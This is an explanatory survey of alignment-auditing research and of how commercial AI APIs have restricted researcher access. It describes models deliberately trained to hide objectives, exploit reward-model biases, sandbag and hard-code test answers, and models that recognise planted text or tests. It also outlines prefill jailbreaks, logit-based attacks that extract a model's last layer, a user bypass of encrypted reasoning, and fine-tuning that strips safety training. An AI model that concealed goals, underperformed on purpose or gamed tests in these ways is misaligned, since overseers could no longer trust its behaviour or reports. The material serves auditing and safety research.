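A tampering test starts from a known danger, such as knowledge of hazardous biology, but sometimes an auditor has to find out what is wrong with a model without knowing what to look for. It is hard to measure how well anyone does this on an ordinary model, because nobody has a complete list of its faults. Researchers therefore train a model to misbehave in one particular way and not to admit it, then give it to auditors who don't know what the misbehaviour is. Because the researchers know the answer, they can score the auditors and their tools. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

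### One hidden objective, four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden objective was to get high scores from a reward model, a program that stands in for human raters during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that end with a film recommendation. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective. One technique that worked was inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into more readable parts. But with four teams and one model, it is hard to separate a tool's value from its users' skill.

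For a more direct comparison, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the model's training on Llama-3.3-70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. An automated interrogator almost never got this copy to confess, even when the interrogator knew the secret or could use prefills. They also tried two ways of sampling text outside the assistant's role, and both essentially failed on the copy. On the original model, having it write the user's messages had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a description of "the assistant" had done so in 11.4%.

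A sparse autoencoder gave a better signal. One of its features was active both when the copy exploited a bias and when it processed the invented documents. However, the researchers already knew what they were looking for. A team that didn't might have overlooked the feature, because in the original Llama model it responded to chemistry terms and machine learning.

The sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues also tested for false alarms, because three of its five models were honest. In the 160 person-hours before it was allowed to train the models, the blue team wrongly flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two real ones. Its activation probes did better than its prompts, and pointed to deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks. But the red team had also trained harmless habits into the models, such as using double negatives, and these set off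 the probes on honest models. The blue team had contradictory evidence and no good way to decide which to trust.

### Fifty-six models and twelve tools

Human auditors are slow, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025) gave the task to AI agents, which can start afresh every time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used such an agent to compare tools on 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include flattering every user, slanting policy discussions towards Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

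The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. For the first, they had a Claude model play a character with the behaviour, and trained the target on about 6,000 of the resulting conversations. For the second, they trained the target on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model with the behaviour.

They also trained the models not to confess, in two ways. Both start from conversations in which an interrogator tries to get the target model to reveal its secret. In supervised training, the target learns to imitate replies from which the researchers have removed any confession. The other method, KTO, also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to write. Before this training, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations confessed on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%. Combining 14 behaviours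 with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gives 56 models.

The auditing agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It always has ordinary chat with the target, including system prompts and conversations over several turns. It keeps notes and finishes with up to ten guesses, and a judge model decides whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. The researchers tested chat alone and chat with each of twelve tools:

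| Tool | What it provides | Needs internals |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | replies that continue an opening written by the agent | no |
| User sampling | messages that the target writes in the user's place | no |
| Text completion | the target's continuation of raw text, with no chat format | no |
| Petri | the 50 most suspicious of about 318 conversations between the target and another model | no |
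| Scaffolded prefill | prefilled replies to 20 or 100 varied prompts, all written by a helper model | no |
| Scaffolded user sampling | user messages from 20 or 100 varied contexts | no |
| Scaffolded text completion | continuations of 20 or 100 varied texts | no |
| Honesty steering | replies with an "honesty" direction added to the activations | yes |
| Prefill steering | replies with a direction that imitates the effect of a prefill | yes |
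| Sparse autoencoder | labelled features that are active on 50 fixed prompts | yes |
| Activation oracle | descriptions of activations by a model trained to interpret them | yes |
| Logit lens | the tokens that activations at a middle layer would predict | yes |

With 16 runs for each pairing of a target with one of the 13 configurations, this makes 11,648 audits.

### What the agent found

In the first release, about 11% of the KTO training pairs mistakenly used a user's message as the text to imitate, so some target models wrote the user's next message after finishing their own reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

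In the corrected results, the agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. With the best scaffolded tools, it succeeded in 51.6% to 58.0% of runs. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier classes of models. On other classes they made little difference or lowered success, by an average of 3.5 and 3.8 points in two of them. Even where white-box tools helped most, the scaffolded black-box tools did better.

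The target's training affected success at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over tools, the success rate was 51.3% on models trained on documents and then given supervised training not to confess, but 22.2% on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. On these harder models, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and the best tool beat it by only 2.1 percentage points.

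Two of the behaviours show when internals can help. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In a version trained on documents, the agent found this in one run out of 16 using chat alone. With the sparse autoencoder, it found features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about policy, and it succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 with the activation oracle, but in 15 with either scaffolded prefill or scaffolded text completion, neither of which uses internals.

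Scaffolded user sampling helped with the models that favoured Anthropic researchers, because the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then made the same claim, compared the replies with those to other users, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how it was planted. No white-box tool helped with these models. The sparse autoencoder, the oracle and the logit lens all worked from fixed prompts, which may explain why they missed a behaviour that depends on who the user is.

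These rates come from generous scoring. Every target has a planted fault, and wrong guesses aren't penalised as long as one of the ten guesses is right. An agent that accused every model of flattery and self-promotion would be right about some of them. An auditor of a commercial model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and AuditBench doesn't measure how often the agent would accuse a normal model.

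### Why good evidence didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They ran each one on fixed inputs and asked another model whether the output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that passed this test often failed to improve the agent's success, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Scaffolded text completion reliably exposed certain behaviours in models trained on documents, while an agent with the plain version found them only about 15% of the time. The scaffolded version works better largely because the helper model writes varied inputs that the agent doesn't try.

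Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the target about a third as often as an agent with chat alone. In half of these runs, it asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. On models trained on documents and supervised not to confess, Petri lowered the agent's success by 5 points, and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

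The agent also struggled to turn clues into the right hypothesis. One set of models cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is a strong hint, but the agent mostly responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. It made similar mistakes with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries correctly described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic over a conversation, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

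The white-box results therefore measure how well the tools work when a small model uses them, and a better investigator could do much better with the same tools. The comparison was also uneven, because the scaffolded tools could take a hint from the agent and try up to 100 new inputs at a time, whereas three of the five white-box tools always returned results for the same 50 prompts. Some of the black-box tools' lead may come from this automation. A sparse autoencoder that the agent could run on prompts it chose might do better.

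### Training a model to report its own behaviour

Someone who has the weights can do more than read activations. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned about 600 versions of one model, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes any of these versions describe what it has learned. If *M* is the original model, Δᵢ the weight change that planted behaviour *i*, and *A* the adapter, the loss for each example is

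L = −log p(description of behaviour i | question), computed with the weights M + Δᵢ + A.

Training changes only *A*, which has to work for every Δᵢ. This encourages *A* to draw on what each version has learned instead of producing one fixed description. A second stage of preference training trains it to give accurate reports rather than invented ones.

On AuditBench, an agent with this adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool that reads or steers activations. These runs probably used the models from before the correction, so the 59% shouldn't be compared with the later 58.0%. The comparison within the study is still the clearest case on AuditBench of white-box access outperforming queries.

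The adapter also has a high rate of false alarms. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to models without the behaviours it had seen in training, it tended to report those behaviours anyway. AuditBench's scoring hardly penalizes these false alarms. On Taylor and colleagues' two sandbagging models, 33.0% of the adapter's replies mentioned something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8% on similar AuditBench models that didn't sandbag. The difference is useful to an auditor comparing many models, but such replies are weak evidence that any single model is sandbagging.

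Collecting enough fine-tuned models to train such an adapter is expensive. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) makes extra training examples by averaging the weights of two existing models and combining their descriptions. On AuditBench's Qwen models, this raised the adapter's success rate at describing the hidden behaviour by 4.7 points. Both methods still require the weights, and an adapter trained for one base model works only on versions of that model.

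### How well planted behaviours represent natural ones

All of AuditBench's targets got their behaviour from narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model mainly on a single habit. This can leave traces in the activations that a fault picked up during ordinary training might not. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters by planting three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in models with about a billion parameters. They used seven methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

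Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's replies. The rate was 10.8% with the researchers' most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the preference training that the original model had gone through. A tool can therefore score several times higher on a planted behaviour than on the same behaviour acquired more naturally. This doesn't show that queries would have done better, since the researchers deliberately kept models whose ordinary outputs revealed little.

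Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that affect an audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, an October study, argue that researchers should check more than whether the planted behaviour appears. A good test model should also keep its general abilities, and its reasoning and activations should look like those of the original. To score the reasoning, they show a judge samples from both models and measure how accurately it tells them apart. If its accuracy is *d*, the score is

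2(1 − d), with a maximum of 1.

The score is 1 if the judge can only guess, and so is right half the time, and 0 if the judge is always right. The 80 published models with planted decision rules averaged 0.467, which corresponds to a judge that is right about 77% of the time. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules with preference training, the models reasoned more naturally and recovered much of their lost ability.

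Such damage doesn't always make a planted behaviour easier to find. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Narrow fine-tuning was already suspected of making internals look too useful, but clumsy training can also make them look less useful than they are.

Wang and colleagues then planted three medical biases in versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Each model favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. An agent used chat alone and white-box tools to audit the 163 models that showed their bias reliably enough. All three white-box tools helped with the racial bias, but steering lowered the average score for the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Chat alone worked better the more a model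 mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (correlation 0.79).

The quality of the test models correlated with these results, but not in a consistent direction. Models with the racial bias showed more signs of it in the Jacobian lens when they had better medical knowledge, while models with the gender bias showed fewer signs of it when they had better chat quality. Wang and colleagues don't claim that damage to the models caused these differences.

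They list AuditBench among the projects that reported only how reliably the planted behaviour appears. A later check of three retrained AuditBench models found that they kept about 95% of the original's performance at following instructions, though they sometimes invented facts or wandered off topic. Three models are too few to show how natural the whole set is. AuditBench is good evidence that automated prompting can beat the white-box tools of early 2026 on models made in these four ways, but much weaker evidence about which would do better on a fault that nobody planted.

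### A test on behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviours that models already had. For example, in 26 of 30 replies, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function, randomNum(10, 2), as returning numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. The parameter names "max" and "min" had misled it, since it made the mistake only once in 30 replies when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

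They turned thousands of such experiments into a test of interpretability tools. An agent saw a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its estimates over reading the conversation alone. This held for agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 4.8, so the weakness of AuditBench's small investigator can't explain the result.

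Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same kinds of tools had helped with planted behaviours because narrow fine-tuning can make a concept active even when nothing in the prompt relates to it, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter's name. The tools often showed both the cause and the behaviour but almost never showed that the two were connected. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder stated the connection for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

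The test is narrower than an audit, because the agent is given the behaviour and a possible cause. It also favours queries by design, since anyone who can query the model can make the edit and see what happens. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars. Internals would be most useful where no edit gives a clear answer, for example when an auditor wants to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Nobody has known answers to such questions to score the tools against.

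Developers already cite auditing games as evidence about their own models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, objecting in part that the games cited in the report weren't clearly representative of the real assessment and that a planted model of about Mythos's level had gone undetected in them.

### What an ordinary customer could repeat

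AuditBench's scaffolded tools count as black-box because they don't need activations or weights, but they need more control over the text than a normal chat interface gives. Some commercial APIs no longer allow prefill. Text completion requires sending text without chat formatting. User sampling requires ending the prompt with the marker that opens the user's turn, so that the model continues as the user. A customer who can do none of these things has roughly the access that produced the 35.5% result.

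The customer could still automate ordinary chat. Petri does this, but its default scenarios mostly test for sabotage, which has little to do with AuditBench's 14 behaviours. None of the twelve tools had a helper model write a large batch of varied, ordinary prompts based on the agent's hints. AuditBench therefore does not show how much of the improvement from 35.5% to 58.0% came from trying more inputs, which any customer can do, and how much came from using inputs outside the chat format.

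## What commercial APIs exposed from 2023 to 2026

In early 2024, an ordinary API account let users read token probabilities, make chosen tokens more likely, fine-tune the model or write the start of its reply, depending on the provider. In December 2026, some accounts allow little more than sending a message and reading the answer.

| Feature | Research it supported | Early 2024 | December 2026 |
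|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | measuring how close a prompt came to working | top five tokens from OpenAI, none from Anthropic | several GPT-5 models reject requests for them; none from Gemini 3 or Claude |
| Bias on chosen tokens | reading the probability of unlikely words | OpenAI and Google | OpenAI's log-probabilities no longer reflect the bias |
| Sampling settings | repeatable runs, or a wider spread of replies | widely available | some OpenAI models with reasoning off; not Claude Fable 5.2 |
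| Prefill | jailbreak tests, audits for hidden behaviour | Claude | an error on Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Fine-tuning | adversarial training on text, tampering tests | self-serve from OpenAI | active existing OpenAI customers only, until 6 January 2027 |
| Visible reasoning | checking how a model reached its answer | no reasoning models on sale yet | summaries or encrypted text |
| Fixed model versions | repeating an experiment | dated versions | dated versions, which OpenAI usually retires with at least six months' notice |

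### Working out a model's size from its token scores

In 2024, two groups of researchers showed that token scores reveal how wide a model is. A model's last layer turns its final activations into one score for each token in the vocabulary. With *h* activations and *l* tokens, the layer is a matrix W with *l* rows and *h* columns, and the scores are

z = Wg,

where *g* is the list of activations. The number *h*, the hidden dimension, is a rough guide to a model's total size. It is much smaller than the vocabulary. The original LLaMA models had hidden dimensions of 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

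In a toy model with two activations, *a* and *b*, three tokens might have the scores *a*, *b* and *a + b*. One prompt could give the scores (2, 1, 3) and another (1, 4, 5). The third score is always the sum of the first two, so the scores from any other prompt are a weighted sum of these two lists. An outsider who sees this pattern across many prompts can conclude that the hidden dimension is 2 without seeing *a* or *b*.

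In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this to real models. They collected score lists for many random prompts and calculated the singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction. Rounding errors add a little variation in every direction, so they looked for a sudden drop in the singular values. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop came after the 2,047th value.

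To get complete score lists from OpenAI's API, Carlini and colleagues used the same token bias as Sitawarin and colleagues. They added a large bias *B* to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the visible top five alongside the model's usual favourite, *R*. To get log-probabilities, the softmax formula subtracts the same constant from every score, so the constant cancels out in a comparison between a boosted token *i* and *R*:

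zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B,

where *y* stands for the log-probabilities that the API returned. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a full list of scores for one prompt takes about 25,000 queries. Finding the hidden dimension takes only slightly more than *h* prompts and slightly more than *h* tokens for each. For *h* = 2,048, that is about 2,050 × 2,050 / 4, or just over a million queries.

The attack found the hidden dimension of OpenAI's ada model (1,024) for $1 and of babbage (2,048) for $2. For $4 and $12, Carlini and colleagues recovered each model's entire last layer, up to multiplication by an unknown *h* by *h* matrix, where *h* is the hidden dimension. They also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed the figure but asked them not to publish it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had the same idea at about the same time and published an estimate of 4,096 in *Logits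 of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

The method can't recover the layers below the last one because they aren't linear. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from learning the last layer, though they worried that someone might extend the attack.

Finlayson and colleagues thought providers might want to keep the leak, because customers could use it to check which model they were getting. The possible score lists form a small subspace that depends on the last layer's weights, so the subspace can serve as a signature of the model. New outputs will almost certainly fall outside the old subspace if the provider secretly swaps in another model, but will stay inside it if the provider only changes a hidden system prompt.

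### What the providers changed

Google and OpenAI both restricted requests that combined a token bias with log-probabilities. OpenAI made its change on 3 March 2024, according to the researchers' blog post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). After that, OpenAI's log-probabilities ignored the bias. This broke research code that had used the bias to read the probabilities of chosen words, including code that measured how close a model was to saying "Sure". Anthropic had never offered a token bias, so the attack didn't work on its models.

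The restriction hindered researchers more than it protected providers. Carlini and colleagues estimated that their attack was ten times cheaper with both features than with a bias alone, so the restriction made the attack more expensive but still possible. Log-probabilities also continued to reveal other details. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out a model's number format from a single API call by searching for a constant that, when added to all 20 log-probabilities, gave numbers that a particular format could store exactly. They found that GPT-4 used a 32-bit format for its scores and GPT-4o a 16-bit one.

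Support for log-probabilities now varies even among OpenAI's models. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, customers reported still getting them from GPT-5.1 with the right combination of settings. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, support for settings differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

Support for sampling settings also varies by model. A customer's table in the thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows that OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept these settings, but that GPT-5.2 accepts temperature when reasoning is off. In *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a customer reports that more OpenAI models now accept temperature with reasoning off. Researchers may have to test each model to learn which settings it accepts.

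Anthropic removed these settings in stages. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 stopped accepting temperature together with top_p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, rejects any non-default value for either setting, according to the *Claude Platform release notes*. Anthropic tells customers to leave the settings out for the current Claude Fable 5.2 in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

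Researchers use temperature to compare prompts and to study rare replies, so losing control of it limits their experiments. At a low temperature, a model gives nearly the same reply every time, so a researcher can attribute a different reply to a change in the prompt. A high temperature makes rare replies more common. Temperature *T* divides every token's score by *T*, which turns the ratio *r* between two tokens' probabilities into r^(1/T). If "I" is 11,000 times as likely as "Sure" to begin a reply at *T* = 1, it is only about 105 times as likely at *T* = 2. A researcher who sees only text could then estimate the original ratio from several thousand one-word samples. The 105-to-1 ratio alone would require fewer, but other unlikely words also become more common. Carlini and colleagues warned that attackers could use temperature to recover token scores, which may be one reason to restrict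 it.

### Copying a model through its outputs

Providers have a stronger commercial reason to hide outputs, which is to make distillation harder. In distillation, someone sends a model many prompts and trains a second model, called the student, to imitate the replies, without needing the original's weights. Log-probabilities make each reply more informative because the student learns how likely the alternatives were as well as which word came next. Written reasoning is even more useful because it shows the student the steps between a question and its answer.

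When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning. Anthropic showed the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 but has since replaced it with encrypted blocks. Customers send these blocks back with each new message so that the model can build on its earlier reasoning.

According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, users could bypass the encryption by editing the conversation before a block of encrypted reasoning and getting Claude to decrypt and print it. Anthropic also describes distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts, and warns that the resulting models can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks.

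Anthropic therefore tied each block to everything that came before it. If a customer changes the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message and sends the block back, the API returns an error. The rule first applied to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, on Claude Fable 5.1 and the Claude 5.5 models. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, it applies to every account. Customers can have the API drop the affected blocks instead, but Claude then continues without that reasoning. On several models, a block also works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one.

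This rules out a useful experiment on prompt injection. Suppose an assistant reads an email with a planted instruction, reasons about it and starts to forward the user's inbox. A researcher might delete the instruction, keep the reasoning and see whether the assistant continues. If it does, the reasoning alone is enough to keep the attack going, and a filter that removes the email afterwards won't stop it. Under the new rule, deleting the instruction also invalidates the reasoning. Anthropic's technical page *Preserved thinking* tells developers who remove injected text to remove every later reasoning block too. That is sensible for a product, but it prevents the researcher from separating the effect of the instruction from that of the reasoning.

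Asking the model to repeat its reasoning may not work either. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* warns that the API may decline such requests, and "reasoning extraction" has its own refusal category.

### The end of prefill

Anthropic once promoted prefill, in which a request contains the start of the model's reply, as a distinctive strength of Claude. *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for getting clean JSON or keeping Claude in character. That changed in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, which returns an error if a request uses prefill, according to Laravel News. Claude Fable 5.2 does the same, and Anthropic recommends putting instructions in the system prompt instead.

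Prefill had been one of the easiest ways to jailbreak Claude, so security is a plausible motive for removing it. An instruction can replace prefill for formatting JSON, but not for studying what a model does after it has begun to comply, because a model that refuses a request will usually also refuse an instruction to start its answer with "Sure".

Prefill was also becoming less reliable as a test, because models can sometimes tell that someone else wrote part of their reply. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) using trivial preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games. Harmless topics mattered because a model might reject harmful text without noticing where it came from. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered consistently across seven wordings, then inserted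 text arguing for the other answer.

When asked whether it had written everything itself, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where the text was inserted, and never raised a false alarm. With the most effective prompting, it recognised 95% of insertions into its reasoning. Models almost never commented on insertions in ordinary text without being asked. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes a similar test on the open model Llama-3.1-70B, in which researchers told the model that they had written the start of half its replies.

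A prefill can also fail without the model recognising it. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position in 48.6% of the tests with inserted reasoning, and in about half of those it still said it had written the text itself. Wang and colleagues can't tell from outputs whether the model had noticed something or just had a strong preference. Across models, the correlation between recognising an insertion and resisting it was only 0.08, so a tester should measure both.

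The results on realistic tasks are harder to interpret. In tests that start a model halfway through a series of seriously harmful actions, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier messages 88% of the time. But Wang and colleagues had no comparable transcripts written by the model itself, so they couldn't measure how often it wrongly disowned its own messages. In coding tasks, some models were more likely to claim successful work as their own. Claude Opus 4.5 also cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in another model's messages, and removing the tags changed how often it disowned them.

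If a model recognises planted text and behaves better because of it, a prefill test will overrate the model's safety. Making the planted text resemble the model's own writing should help, since showing the writer model a few of the target's replies made explicit recognition less common. Researchers can still plant text in conversations with current Claude models by inventing earlier turns, because the API accepts turns written by other companies' models, but Claude models can recognise these turns too. In a test with replaced earlier turns, Claude Opus 4.6 rated a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time (AUROC 0.80).

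### Fine-tuning and fixed versions

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company announced its current fine-tuning API in August 2023 and announced on 7 May 2026 that it would close the self-serve service in three steps. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access that day. Those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027, though their existing models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

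OpenAI gave no reason in its notice. A customer who quoted the company's email in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. Preventing misuse is another possible reason. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. The model then complied with most harmful requests. Providers can screen training data for harmful examples, but fine-tuning on harmless text can also weaken refusals.

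After the closure, outsiders can no longer try even the crudest form of adversarial training on text with OpenAI's models. They also can't run the brief fine-tuning that Che and colleagues used to estimate a model's worst behaviour. A little fine-tuning can undo a lot of safety training, which makes this test useful to evaluators and worrying to providers.

Retiring a model also makes published results about it impossible to check, though Anthropic lets researchers request continued access to some retired models. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but sometimes only two weeks for previews. It scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the target of Hayase and colleagues' attack, to shut down on 28 September 2026, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to shut down on 23 October. The o3 model, which OpenAI used as a comparison when it decided to release gpt-oss, is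 due to shut down on 11 December. A researcher who doubts an old result can repeat the attack on a newer model, but a different result won't show that the first was wrong.

### Unreleased models and safeguards

However much an API exposes, it covers only the models that a company has released. The essay *Model access for third-parties*, from late June 2026, argues that outsiders may fall further behind company staff. It expects public models to lag the best internal ones by three to six months. In one forecast for February 2029, which assumes that progress keeps accelerating, the newest internal model makes software research 84 times faster, compared with 9 times for a model three months older and 3.3 times for one six months older. The forecast is speculative, and the essay says these figures probably overstate the gap for outsiders' work.

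At the time of the essay, the strongest models weren't on public sale. Anyone can now use Claude Fable 5.2, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is only for organisations that pass Anthropic's verification. Anthropic describes the two as having the same capabilities, so much of the difference between a public model and a restricted one can lie in the safeguards.

The essay predicted that safeguards wouldn't be a major obstacle for outside researchers, but several people who replied had already run into them. One said that cybersecurity safeguards had become a huge problem for their group's work on AI control, which studies how to use models safely even if they try to misbehave. Someone at the research organisation Forethought reported being blocked fairly often while reviewing documents and working on strategy. Someone at METR, which evaluates AI systems, said that working under Fable's safeguards all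 the time would seriously hamper its measurements of how well models do AI research. These are anecdotes, and some concern an early version of the safeguards. Still, robustness researchers are especially likely to trigger a classifier, because a jailbreak test contains the same text as a real attack.

According to another reply, having the newest model matters most when researchers use it to speed up their work, but fine-tuning, prefill and access to internals matter more when they study the model itself. A researcher with early access to the best model but only a chat interface could write code faster but still couldn't run most experiments that need internals.

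### Training services for open-weight models

While access to closed models narrowed, open ones became easier to train. In October 2025, Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune open-weight models on the company's hardware. The customer writes the training loop on an ordinary computer and sends instructions over the internet. One instruction runs a batch of text through the model and computes the gradient of a loss, a second updates a LoRA adapter, and a third samples text from the updated model. Customers can also download the trained adapter.

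This gives researchers more control than OpenAI's fine-tuning service did. They can attack a model after every update, choose what to train on next and write their own loss from the model's log-probabilities. That is enough for adversarial training on text, including with a loss that pushes the model away from harmful replies. But Tinker's basic instructions at launch didn't support editing activations, which latent adversarial training requires, so researchers still have to run the model on hardware they control for those experiments.

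Thinking Machines can offer this partly because the models' weights are already public, which leaves it less to protect. Distilling the models through the service would be pointless, and a customer who wanted to remove a model's refusals could do so elsewhere. The company mainly sells customers a way to avoid running the hardware themselves, which can be a serious obstacle with the largest open models.

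Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months, so researchers who train open models are studying somewhat older capabilities. A service may lag further if it doesn't offer the newest open models. A gap of a few months matters little for developing a training method, but the result won't show how a particular closed model would respond to the same training.

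## Giving outsiders deeper access without giving them the weights

Outsiders need more access than the public API provides to learn how a particular closed model responds to an attack on its activations or to further training. Developers worry that deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Most proposals therefore try to let outsiders run experiments on a model without being able to copy it, though not all auditors think they need such access.

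### Do auditors need to look inside?

Casper and colleagues list five weaknesses of black-box audits. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they must guess which ones matter. They can't study parts of the system separately, such as the model without its output filter. Their results can be misleading, partly because a developer who knows the tests can fix those cases and leave the underlying flaw. Explanations based on outputs alone often get the cause wrong. An audit that finds a failure also gives the developer little help in repairing it, beyond some examples to train on.

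Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, replied on her blog mathbabe in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She agrees that black-box auditors can't separate a system's components, explain its decisions reliably or offer much help with repairs, but she thinks their job is only to decide whether something is going wrong. If an algorithm treats Black patients badly, the audit should show that, and engineers can look for the cause. An auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have an incentive to find fixable ones.

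O'Neil rejects the other two criticisms outright. She doesn't guess at inputs, because she uses all the historical data she can get to see how the system treated real people. She also doesn't mind if a system's reasoning looks flawed, as long as it consistently passes a well-designed set of discrimination tests.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. O'Neil wants to know whether a system already in use harms the people it makes decisions about. Next year's patients will probably resemble last year's, so this is an average-case question, and auditors can answer it well from outputs. Casper and colleagues also want to know what a system might do with inputs that nobody has sent yet. An unreleased model has no historical data, and an attacker will look for prompts that ordinary users never wrote.

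O'Neil's method also requires records of real decisions, which API customers don't have. She gets them from the companies that use an algorithm, sometimes because a regulator insists. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent would be a large sample of its users' conversations. Her argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that every audit needs the weights, but it doesn't show that an ordinary API account is enough. Historical records also avoid the problem that language models may behave differently when they recognise a test, but they can reveal a harm only after it has happened.

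Casper and colleagues worry that a weak audit may be worse than none if it gives the public false confidence. They also expect early auditing practices to become rules, and note that companies have lobbied for limited access. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Experiments since 2024 have given stronger support for fine-tuning access than for gradient attacks on text, because a few steps of fine-tuning recovered knowledge that prompting had not.

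### Research APIs

A research API would work like a commercial one, with extra functions for approved users. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed AI researchers about the functions they needed and reviewed published studies to see which functions they had used. Some researchers had dropped projects for lack of access, including work on behaviours that only the most capable models show.

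Bucknall and Trager recommend that a research API offer token scores, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, stable model versions, more information about each model, and families of related models. With these, robustness researchers could run tampering tests, a few rounds of adversarial training on text, and attacks guided by token scores. If a family included the same model before and after safety training, they could also measure what the training changed.

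Bucknall and Trager's list of possible functions includes activations and gradients, but this core set does not. Many evaluations in 2023 needed only sampling, while interpretability research often had to read and change a model's internals. The list's entry for gradients covers the gradient with respect to the weights, but GCG and latent adversarial training use gradients with respect to tokens or activations. A provider would therefore have to decide which kinds to return.

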